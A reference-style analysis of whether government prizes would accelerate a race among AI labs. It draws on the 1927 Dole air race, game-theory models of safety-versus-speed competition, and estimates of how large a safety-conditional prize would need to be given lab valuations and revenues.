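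The race soon lost its original purpose, because others made the crossing first. In late June two Army lieutenants, Lester Maitland and Albert Hegenberger, flew from Oakland to Honolulu in just under 26 hours, and two civilians reached Hawaii in July. The contestants could still win the money, and the race went ahead on August 16 with eight aircraft.

| Aircraft | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
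| *Woolaroc* | Finished first, in 26 hours and 17 minutes | 0 |
| *Aloha* | Finished second, about two hours later | 0 |
| *Golden Eagle* | Disappeared over the Pacific | 2 |
| *Miss Doran* | Turned back with engine trouble, took off again and disappeared | 3 |
| *Dallas Spirit* | Turned back, then disappeared three days later while searching for the others | 2 |
| *Oklahoma* | Turned back with engine trouble | 0 |
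| *El Encanto* | Crashed on take-off | 0 |
| *Pabco Pacific Flyer* | Failed to take off twice and crashed | 0 |

Three more men had died in the week before the race. George Covell and R. S. Waggener hit a sea cliff in fog on their way to Oakland, and Arthur Rogers died on a test flight. Two Army airmen then died searching for the missing aircraft. Published death tolls vary. The Los Angeles Times' *Pacific Quest Brought Dark Days for Aviation* counts ten, leaving out the Army airmen. The Pan Am Historical Foundation's *Lessons Learned, the 1927 Dole Race* counts twelve. Hawaii Aviation's *Arthur C. Goebel*, an excerpt from a 1966 history, gives eleven, but the individual deaths add up to twelve.

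Dole asked a committee for rules so that the race "may cost no brave man either his life or limb". Federal inspectors required every aircraft to carry a life raft, emergency rations and 15 percent more fuel than the trip should need. Each crew needed a certified navigator, and a Navy lieutenant, Ben Wyatt, set a demanding examination for the navigators.

The inspections did some good. The examiners rejected a navigator who had got lost on a local flight over Oakland. On the day of the race they disqualified a biplane that would probably have run out of fuel about 300 miles short of Oahu. Its owner was furious, though the two men due to fly it were reportedly relieved. Six crews had not qualified by the day before the original start, so Wyatt had the race postponed for four days over Dole's objection. Arthur Goebel, who won the race in *Woolaroc*, said decades later that Wyatt had saved some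 contestants from being lost at sea.

But HistoryNet says the inspectors "did a lousy job of enforcing their requirements". Auggie Pedlar, the pilot of *Miss Doran*, had flown fewer than the 200 hours the organisers required and had worked more as a wing-walker than as a pilot. He also carried a passenger, a 22-year-old schoolteacher named Mildred Doran, in space that could have held 20 gallons of fuel. When the engine misfired, Pedlar turned back, and mechanics worked on it while the other aircraft flew on. Doran was in tears and the navigator urged her to stay behind, but she got back in.

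*Aloha* was arguably worse, but it survived. Its pilot, Martin Jensen, wasn't sure of having an aircraft until five days before take-off, so his mechanics rigged up the fuel system in a hurry, without a gauge. The only way to know the tank was full was to pump until petrol overflowed, and according to Hawaii Aviation, the navigator was chain-smoking. Flying low in fog and darkness, Jensen hit the top of a wave. He had no radio, and once circled for two and a half hours before the navigator could get a position from the sun. They landed with four or five gallons of fuel left and collected $10,000.

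Only *Woolaroc* could both send and receive radio messages. The Los Angeles Times lists the lack of radio equipment among the main causes cited for the crashes, along with pilot error, inexperience and heavy fuel loads. *Golden Eagle* could receive signals, and it carried flotation bags, flares and a raft with its own sail in case it came down at sea. People said it could float for a month, but no one ever found any identifiable wreckage.

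Four aircraft set out across the ocean that day after passing the inspections, and two of them vanished.

The Army flight in June was much better prepared than the race contestants, although it would have failed the race's fuel rule. Its aircraft had a range of just over 2,500 miles for a 2,418-mile trip, a reserve of about 4 percent. Its radio navigation equipment also broke down soon after take-off. But the aircraft had three engines, the Army had been planning such a flight since 1919, and Hegenberger was one of the Army's leading experts on long-distance navigation. The Army had also made no public announcement, so nobody was expecting the flight on a particular date.

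This is one flight, so it can't prove that the prize made the difference. The civilians who crossed in July were also outside the race, and they ran out of fuel and came down in trees. Flying to Hawaii in 1927 was dangerous with or without a prize. The strongest evidence against the race comes from decisions people made because of its date, such as Jensen's fuel system, and after it had started, such as sending *Miss Doran* off again.

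Dole had hoped to encourage a regular air service to Hawaii. Newspapers that had promoted the race later called it "aviation asininity". When Pan American Airways prepared to open a Pacific route in 1935, two of its directors resigned, fearing another debacle. The service opened anyway, and in HistoryNet's view the race never slowed airline traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times, the deaths sped up the search for better equipment, including radios, and this may be true.

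### Who bears the risk

The pilots risked mainly their own lives. The two Army searchers were exceptions, and Mildred Doran was arguably another, but Jensen's lack of a fuel gauge put nobody in Honolulu in danger. If an AI lab cut its testing short, most of the people it endangered would not have entered the race or stood to win anything.

This problem is probably worse for AI than it was in the Dole race. The pilots were risking their own lives, yet several took off in aircraft that frightened other people. A lab's executives would suffer only part of the harm from a dangerous model, so their caution would probably protect the public less.

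Other differences make AI look safer. Dole's $25,000 attracted people who weren't qualified to fly over an ocean, but no prize will bring such unqualified people into frontier AI. The labs also employ people to find problems, and they can stop and test again, which a pilot halfway to Hawaii can't do. Prize money would also matter less to AI companies, which are already racing for far larger commercial rewards, than it did to the entrants in 1927, for whom it was most of the reason to enter.

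Dole did make safety a condition of his prize, since nobody could start without passing the inspections. But a crew that carried a two-way radio or spent another month on its fuel system earned nothing extra for it, and the extra month would have made it miss the race. An AI prize with a single pass mark would likewise give labs no reward for further safety work, and the time spent on that work could lose them the prize. Thorough checks would also be harder for AI than they were for Dole's inspectors, who could work out from an aircraft's tanks how far it should be able to fly.

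## How a reward for arriving first changes speed and risk

Economists can't observe the same AI race both with and without a prize, so the evidence comes from formal models in which each lab does what is best for itself given what its rivals do. Governments can't use these models to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. The models are more useful for identifying which feature of a reward makes labs hurry. That feature seems to be the gap between what the winner gets and what the losers get.

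### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest model. Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and everyone gets nothing.

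For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5 and loses to a team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.7. The winning team is less capable, and its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

The model also includes enmity, a number for how much a team minds losing. At enmity 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. At 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much to the team as its own, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

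The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing only its own safety level. With a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
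| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually mean more danger. Lowering its safety level hurts a team only if it wins, and a team is less likely to win in a larger field. The exception is when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more to winning than skimping on safety. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, gets a different result from a model in which players push an unsafe activity towards an unknown limit. In that model, adding a second competitor increases the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless.

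Knowing more about teams' capabilities also tends to make the race more dangerous. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. If it were more careful, the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own safety and overtake. Teams that have no idea who is ahead are always the safest in this model.

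Armstrong and colleagues don't consider prizes, but their formula can easily include one. Take the five teams in the top right of the table, whose risk is 20 percent. Suppose a government offers a prize that raises the value of winning from 1 to 2, and pays it only to the winner and only if there is no disaster. Losing to a safe winner is still worth 0.5. Enmity, the gap between these two values as a fraction of the value of winning, rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the risk rises to 47 percent. If the government instead splits the same money equally among all five teams, winning is worth 1.2 and losing to a safe winner is worth 0.7. Enmity then falls to 0.42 and the risk to 4 percent.

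A prize that pays nothing after a disaster can still make a disaster more likely. It gives the winner more to lose, but it also makes every team more eager to win. These effects cancel out only at enmity 1, when losing is already worth nothing. The prize raises the risk most when the losers would otherwise have been reasonably content.

Taking money from the winner also narrows the gap between the rewards for coming first and second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same model to study a pledge by AI companies to give away a large part of any enormous profits. With a smaller gap, the leading company takes more care. Under many of the conditions examined, companies would expect to gain by signing, because no company profits from a race that ends in disaster. These results assume that every company signs and that the winner keeps its promise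 once it is extremely powerful.

### A contest over arrival dates

Armstrong's model lets teams choose how careful to be, but it has no timeline, so it can't show how much sooner a prize would bring powerful AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes a timeline. Its model follows several labs through a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

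Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent. The lab chooses a constant share for capability research and gives customers the rest. A larger share for capability research makes the lab arrive sooner, but the effect is modest because its supply of computing power keeps growing. Halving the share from 50 to 25 percent lengthens the time to arrival from 18 months to about 22.

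Some of the danger comes from having a powerful model at all, and some from training a more powerful one whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces both dangers. A slower lab reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends longer at each level. Delay helps only if the added knowledge reduces danger more than the extra time increases it. With Gan's numbers it does, but if labs learned nothing about safety while they waited, delay would only add danger.

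Gan measures danger as a hazard, meaning the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened already. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11 percent probability of catastrophe. The "value of a month" is how much one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard.

The labs compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by a fixed factor, about 1.08 in the baseline, so a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three arrive together. Arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prize and everything else all the labs own.

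Suppose one of three labs considers waiting another month. Its own work accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, so waiting removes only a third of the hazard that the industry would remove if all three waited. But the lab bears the whole cost of getting its money later, and it loses some of its chance of winning. The labs stop slowing down at the point where these gains and losses balance:

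V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Gan's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | The value of a month: the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes | 8.3% a month when the labs race |
| N | The number of labs | 3 |
| r | The discount rate: what a lab loses by waiting a month for its money | 0.25% a month |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly the contest rewards an early arrival | 0.075 per month |
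| Π (capital pi) | The value of the prize that only the winner gets | 3 times B |
| B | The value that each lab has without winning, if there is no catastrophe | The unit of measurement |
| π (small pi) | The winner-only prize as a share of the whole industry's value | 0.50 |

Gan calls the right-hand side of the equation the "hurdle." A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would remove more hazard than the hurdle. In the baseline, impatience contributes 0.75 percentage points (three labs times 0.25) and the contest contributes 7.5, so the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month.

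If one rule slowed all the labs equally, the hurdle would be just 0.25 percent. Some lab would still win the prize, so the labs together would lose nothing from the contest, and they would take all of the hazard into account. The three labs would benefit greatly as a group from a month of delay that removed 5 percent, but each would refuse to delay alone.

The racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs jointly, they take 69 months and the risk is 6 percent. This rule almost halts capability research, leaving it 0.06 percent of computing power. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than 12 months would still leave a 47 percent risk.

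If the commercial prize went to a lab by lottery, regardless of arrival dates, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 percent with no rule at all. Measured this way, the contest accounts for about nine-tenths of the extra risk. Its share is only 39 percent when Gan reverses the order of the steps, first making each lab count all the hazard from its own research and then removing the contest. The two problems multiply each other, so it isn't very meaningful to ask which is to blame.

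### Adding a public prize

A public prize for the winner alone adds to Π, while a reward that every lab receives if there is no catastrophe adds to B. Both cost the government the same, but they move the hurdle in opposite directions.

Gan doesn't run these cases, so the hurdles below are this reference's own calculations from the baseline formula. The risks are rough estimates based on Gan's results at similar hurdles. A reward of 3B is as large as the commercial prize.

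| Public reward | π | Hurdle, per month | Approximate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 8.3% | 75% |
| 3B to the winner alone | 0.67 | 10.8% | 81% |
| 3B divided equally among the three labs | 0.33 | 5.8% | Between 53% and 66% |
| 0.3B to the winner alone | 0.52 | 8.6% | Between 75% and 79% |
| 0.3B divided equally among the three labs | 0.48 | 7.9% | Between 66% and 75% |

With the winner-only prize of 3B, a lab would refuse a month of delay that removed 9 or 10 percent of the hazard, though it would have accepted that delay without the prize. With the shared reward, it would accept a month of delay that removed only 6 percent, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and doesn't have to win the race to keep the reward.

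A prize can also combine the two. The formula implies that a mixed reward leaves the hurdle unchanged if the winner-only share of the reward equals the commercial prize's share of the industry's value. In the baseline, where that share is one half, the labs speed up if more than half of the public money is reserved for the winner and slow down if less than half is. If the market favours the winner less, a sponsor has to share more of the money to avoid making the race worse.

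Gan varies how strongly the market favours the winner (π) while holding the value of an early arrival fixed. When π is 0.25, the labs put 8 percent of their computing power into capability research and the risk is 49 percent. The risk rises to 75 percent at 0.50 and 81 percent at 0.75. It levels off mainly because the labs run out of computing power, so these figures are not evidence that adding to the winner's prize does little harm. At 0.75, the labs put 95 percent into capability research and 5 percent into safety, leaving nothing for customers. No real company could do this for long, but the model allows it because it ignores income from customers during the race.

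The shared reward looks very good in the table partly because the number of labs is fixed. Other things equal, Gan's hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. If a shared reward of 3B attracted a fourth lab, the hurdle would be about 7.8 percent instead of 5.8, and most of the benefit would disappear. Few companies could enter such a race, but several might try if the government paid everyone who finished.

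### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes the baseline as an illustrative scenario, not an estimate. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that half of the industry's value goes only to the winner. The dollar value of that half, and therefore of a prize of 3B, is a separate question.

The least well-supported number is the one for how strongly the market rewards arriving early. Gan chooses the value that makes three selfish labs put exactly half of their computing power into capability research, rather than measuring it in any market. The contest therefore explains most of the race partly because Gan sets its strength to account for whatever impatience and the shared hazard don't explain.

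The prize matters less in the second case, where the risk at full speed is 25 percent. The racing hurdle is then only 1.7 percent a month. For the labs to race as hard as before, the contest must be much weaker, with a year's lead multiplying a lab's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5. The common rule still helps, cutting the risk from 25 to 3.8 percent, but the contest's average share of the extra risk falls from 65 to 44 percent. A winner-only prize of 3B would still raise the hurdle, to about 2 percent, and sharing the money would still lower it, to about 1.4 percent.

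If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value for the contest produces the race that Gan assumes, because impatience alone would make the labs go faster. Gan mentions that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Those researchers weren't asked about a full-speed race, so their answers don't refute the baseline, but someone who accepts them shouldn't use this model to predict the effect of a prize. The fit also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months, which is a problem because many people worry about a short takeoff.

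The direction of the result is more certain than its size. It requires that the market reward early arrival and that delay become less valuable as the labs slow down. The two models also reach it in quite different ways. Armstrong's model leaves out time and has teams choose their level of safety, while the labs in Gan's model choose their speed but can't change their safety.

### What a safety condition might do

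Gan holds safety research constant, so the model can't show what a safety condition on the prize would do. Such a condition is supposed to make labs take more care, but the labs in this model can do that only by slowing down. The winner-only row in the table is therefore a prediction about a prize for capability that is cancelled if there is a catastrophe, not about a prize with a good test of safeguards.

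Gan comes closest to testing this in a set of runs that make every lab spend more on safety. Because the added safety makes research less risky, the labs do more of it, but not enough to cancel the benefit. When the safety share rises from 5 to 10 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 59 percent, and the risk falls only from 75 to 67.5 percent. With a safety share of 25 percent, the labs put all their remaining computing power into research, and the risk is 54 percent.

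That last case is encouraging for supporters of a safety-conditional prize, because the labs are already using all their computing power and even a large winner-only prize couldn't speed them up. If the condition got every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the prize would reduce the risk despite rewarding the winner. But the condition would have to change the behaviour of all the labs, including those that expect to lose and so have little reason to meet it. Judges would also have to reward safeguards that work, and a lab can spend a quarter of its computing power on safety without producing any that work.

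Gan applies the same runs to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, but it sets no limit on speed and no penalties. In the model, such audits can reduce risk if they increase safety work or make it more productive, but they won't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by arriving early. If the audits made safety research more productive, the labs would go faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the benefit. A winner-only prize would start from a worse position than the accord because, although meant to improve safeguards, it would also make arriving early more valuable.

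*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which each firm divides limited resources between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safe. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share into speed. Beyond a certain number, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. They do so "because other firms are racing," Dziuda says in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A firm that drops out still suffers from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

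This makes it harder to defend a prize on the grounds that no sensible company would want to win an unsafe race, since a company might know the race was a bad bet and enter anyway. In a model like this, a prize paid only for arriving safely would increase the value of both speed and safety to a firm, and it isn't obvious which would increase more. In Armstrong's model, the value of speed increases more, except when losing is already worth nothing.

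A prize might also attract investors, giving the labs more to spend. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of transformative AI, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, more money can make the outcome safer when there are only a few firms, because each can afford more safety work as well as more speed. The economists also favour spending public money on a government project that puts safety first, which could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Unlike a prize for the first lab, such a project wouldn't make winning the private race more valuable.

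### When labs can respond to each other

A lab might slow down without a prize or a rule and hope that the others follow. In Gan's baseline, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the same rule would achieve if it applied to everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

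Anthropic's decision to postpone training might have less influence on its rivals under a shared reward. When one lab slows a little, each rival becomes more likely to win and so has more to lose, but it also gains more from another month's lead. With Gan's baseline numbers, these effects exactly cancel for small changes in speed. With a shared reward of 3B, the second effect would outweigh the first, so rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up slightly. All the labs would still start out slower, which is the main benefit of sharing.

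The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once, whereas real labs watch each other and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above the threshold, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

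The economists compare two patterns. In one, both firms race at full speed forever. In the other, which they call pacing, the leader waits for its rival and for the safety threshold to catch up, and then both firms advance together along the threshold. When the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting cooperation isn't. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can last, and the firms may end up racing even though both would prefer to pace. When the danger is high, only pacing is stable. In one example, a leader on the safety threshold faces a rival that never slows. The leader races from the start, although it would lose only about 1.5 percent of its value by slowing to the speed at which safety advances until the rival caught up, and then racing again.

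*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion, that players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be, because they all share the loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can be more careful because the leader lowers the danger by waiting. Which model is closer to reality depends on whether a lab becomes noticeably safer by holding back, and a lab with a close rival may well doubt that it would.

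Fudenberg and Koh's model can roughly represent a prize for the winner as a reward that grows with a firm's lead. In the model, a firm's profit rises at a rate α (alpha) with its own capability and falls at a rate β (beta) with its rival's. Safety advances at a speed g, where 1 is the firms' top speed. Pacing can last if the effective hazard, a measure of the danger of racing, is at least (1 − g)(α − β). Racing can last if it is at most (1 − g)α. A reward for being ahead raises α and β equally, so the minimum hazard for pacing stays the same, while the maximum hazard for racing rises.

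With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, racing can last up to an effective hazard of 1.0. If the reward adds 1 to both α and β, that limit rises to 1.5. At an effective hazard of 1.2, the reward would make a permanent race possible, but pacing would still be possible too. This is milder than Gan's result, in which a larger winner-only prize always pushes the labs towards a faster race. If the labs already expected each other to pace, they might continue to, and the harm from the prize would depend on whether it changed those expectations.

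The labs could keep pacing only if they could see what their rivals were doing. A lab can train a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and Fudenberg and Koh find that over a range of risks, pacing breaks down if this delay is too long. The lab that breaks away builds a lead before its rival can react, and then keeps it. A reward for being ahead makes a hidden lead more valuable, so the labs would need to reveal their progress sooner than they would without the reward. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, and they could help if they reported on progress as well as safety.

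This seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in Armstrong's model choose their safety levels only once, so knowing that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms that can respond to each other may use the same knowledge to check that everyone is keeping to a slower pace.

But watching a rival doesn't always prevent disaster. An earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), considers firms that can stop but can't start again. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop before the danger exceeds a definite limit, provided that continuing eventually becomes too risky to be worth it. If the news travels too slowly, they may never stop, which makes disaster certain. The same happens if each firm thinks it too likely that its rival is irrational and will never stop. At intermediate levels of trust,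 faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A prize for finishing first would give both another reason to keep going.

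## How large the reward would have to be, and whether it would be paid

A lab that skips its safeguards cannot win a prize that is conditional on safety, but it can still win the market. The prize therefore has to be large enough that a lab prefers a smaller chance of winning both to a larger chance of winning the market alone.

### The smallest prize that works

This calculation is this reference's own illustration. Suppose N equally good labs are all careful, so each has a 1/N chance of finishing first. The winner gets a market worth M and a government prize G. If one lab skips its safeguards, its chance of winning the market rises to q, but the judges notice and deny it the prize.

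A careful lab can expect (M + G)/N, and a careless one can expect qM. Carelessness doesn't pay as long as:

G ≥ M(Nq − 1)

Suppose three labs are competing for a market worth $400 billion. If skipping the safeguards raises a lab's chance of winning from 33 to 40 percent, a careless lab can expect $160 billion on average. A prize of $80 billion gives a careful lab the same expectation, because it then has a one-third chance of $480 billion. If skipping the safeguards raises the chance to 50 percent, the prize has to be $200 billion.

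The odds in Gan's baseline show how much of a head start these percentages represent for the same three labs:

| Head start from skipping safeguards | Chance of winning | Smallest prize |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 33.7% | $5 billion |
| One month | 35% | $20 billion |
| Just under four months | 40% | $80 billion |
| Just over nine months | 50% | $200 billion |

With the much weaker contest of Gan's second case, a four-month head start would call for a prize of roughly $10 billion.

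A lab also has its own reasons to avoid a disaster. Suppose that winning without safeguards carries a 10 percent chance of one:

| What the disaster costs the lab | Smallest prize if q is 0.40 | Smallest prize if q is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $80 billion | $200 billion |
| The market it has just won | $32 billion | $140 billion |
| That market and $400 billion of other value | No prize needed | $80 billion |

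These savings depend on what the lab believes. If its executives put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and expect that a disaster would lose them only the market, the prize needed falls from $80 billion to about $75 billion. The labs most tempted to skip safeguards are probably the ones that worry least, so the sponsor would have to make the prize large enough to persuade them.

The prize must also be larger if a careless lab might fool the judges. A one in four chance of fooling them raises the required prize from $200 billion to $320 billion. If the chance is two in three, no prize is large enough, because each extra dollar adds as much to a careless lab's expected winnings as to a careful lab's.

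The formula also assumes that the other labs are being careful. Suppose skipping safeguards doubles a lab's odds, raising its chance of winning from 33 to 50 percent when its two rivals are careful. If both rivals have already skipped theirs, a careful lab has only a 20 percent chance of winning, and keeping it careful would take a prize of $267 billion. A $230 billion prize could therefore keep labs careful if they all started that way but would be too small to change their behavior once they had all skipped safeguards, which is a reason to announce it early.

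A prize that meets the condition could still lead labs to hurry through everything the judges don't examine.

### Bidding against investors

The $400 billion market is probably too small a reward. Anthropic closed its first day of trading, November 19, at a value of about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). A funding round earlier that month valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). If three labs are equally likely to win the market, each lab's chance is worth about $133 billion, or about a tenth of OpenAI's valuation.

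If three labs were each worth as much as OpenAI and half their combined value went only to the winner, as in Gan's baseline, the market would be worth nearly $1.9 trillion. The prize would then have to be at least $375 billion if q is 0.40 and about $940 billion if q is 0.50.

Even $80 billion is a lot of money for these companies. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion as of October 31, up $10 billion in a month. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding shares given to staff, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. The prize would cover OpenAI's losses at that rate for almost two years.

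Computing is the largest expense. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to six partners over a decade, and that it must pay many of these bills whether or not it uses the computers. A lab in this position can't save much by pausing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that the company's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything.

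| Yardstick | Amount | An $80 billion prize is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annualised revenue in October | $81 billion | About one year's worth |
| Anthropic's five largest computing contracts, once delivered | $103 billion a year | About nine months' worth |
| Money Anthropic raised from its listing and a private sale of shares | $107.3 billion | About three-quarters |
| Vaccine commitment of 2009 | $1.5 billion | 53 times as much |
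| Quantum Genesis Q | Up to $215 million | About 370 times as much |
| Cancer prize in the AI Grand Challenges bill | $10 million | 8,000 times as much |

Governments have run prizes on a far smaller scale. In the three-lab example, a prize of $1.5 billion would outweigh a shortcut that raised a lab's chance of winning by about an eighth of a percentage point. It might pay for a couple of days of extra testing. That testing could still be worthwhile, since a lab can add some safeguards without adopting all of them, but the prize wouldn't change who wins or how carefully they build.

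The sum would also be hard to keep up to date. CNA gives Anthropic's revenue as $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. If Congress had set a prize early in 2025 equal to the company's 2024 revenue, it would now be worth less than two days of sales. Valuations change quickly too. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion, and that a month later some were considering $1.1 trillion.

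### Whether prestige could replace the money

Supporters can reply that honour matters more than cash. Medals had more effect than money in the Royal Agricultural Society's competitions, and cash may not mean much to lab founders who are already rich. Dario Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers.

An award for safeguards might bring in business, as the society's medals did. Mint reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September. If an official award permanently raised the company's profits by 5 percent, its market value might rise by about 5 percent too, or $90 billion. Its owners would gain more from that than from the $80 billion prize, and the award would cost the government almost nothing.

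The 5 percent is a guess, and the real figure could easily be zero. Customers may care about a safety award that concerns their own data, but much less about one that concerns a catastrophe affecting everyone. The first lab to build transformative AI will be famous anyway, so the award would have to draw attention to the lab's safeguards, which is harder.

Prestige for the first lab would also encourage labs to rush. Lindbergh's rivals wanted the fame as well as Orteig's $25,000. The government could instead certify every lab that passed. The certificate would be less impressive, but a lab would suffer if it were the only one without it.

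### Rewards other than cash

Instead of paying a cash prize, the government could promise to buy AI services from a lab that passes the tests, so taxpayers would get something for their money. But Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic keeps only 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. A contract would therefore have to bring in about $120 billion in sales to match $80 billion in cash. Anthropic also says that customers want more computing power than it has, so a promise to buy would be worth much less to it than to a company that needed customers.

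That shortage makes computing time an attractive reward. It's also a risky one, because a lab with more computing power can train a more capable model sooner. The government could restrict the time to safety research, but Anthropic treats its computers as a single pool for all its work. If a national laboratory took over the safety experiments, the company could train models on the computers those experiments had been using.

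Quicker approval is useful only where labs need approval. A government that adopted Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days could offer the shorter wait to labs with better safeguards. In Gan's baseline, with a $400 billion market, a month's head start is worth almost $7 billion to a lab, and the treasury would pay nothing. But this would reward careful labs by letting them wait less, which makes sense only if the tests are a good substitute for waiting.

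Liability protection is the reward that has come closest to becoming law. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, deals with outside organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version that would have given developers of certified models a legal presumption in their favour if someone sued over harm from those models.

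The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't include that presumption. If someone sues a developer, the fact that an audit took place under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A careful developer could use the audit to help show that it behaved reasonably, but could still lose. Ignoring the standards wouldn't by itself make a developer liable.

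SB 813 doesn't require audits, and under its terms the state doesn't endorse any model. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls it a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. A state agency then has until January 1, 2028, to write the rules for approving assessors. The assessors may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. So the law offers very little reward for passing an audit, but it could create the kind of assessors that a prize would need.

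The earlier version would have been a stronger but more dangerous incentive. A lab that knows it is safe from lawsuits has less to lose if it becomes careless after passing. The reward would also leave the people harmed to bear more of the losses.

Ordinary federal prize rules place most of the risk on entrants. The U.S. Code's *Prize competitions* requires them to waive most claims against the government and either carry insurance for injuries and damage to others or show that they can pay for them. The agency decides how much insurance is enough and may waive the requirement. An insurer seems unlikely to cover the worst damage that transformative AI might do, so an agency would probably have to require far less coverage than the possible damage.

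### Can a government bind itself to pay?

A prize motivates a lab less if the lab doubts that the government will pay it. If labs think there is a 50% chance of payment, the prize would have to be $160 billion to have the same effect as a guaranteed $80 billion.

American law already lets any federal agency run a prize that could advance its mission. Congress added this general authority in January 2011, when it renewed the America COMPETES Act, a law on science and technology. The agency must publish the rules, the amount and the basis for choosing a winner. The head of the agency must approve awarding more than $1 million, and the agency must notify two congressional committees and wait 30 days before offering more than $50 million. The same limits apply to noncash awards.

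The most useful rule for an entrant is that an agency can't announce a prize until Congress has appropriated the full amount, or until a private donor or a state, local or tribal government has committed it in writing. The winner therefore wouldn't have to wait for a new vote in Congress. By contrast, most of the money for Quantum Genesis Q still depends on future votes.

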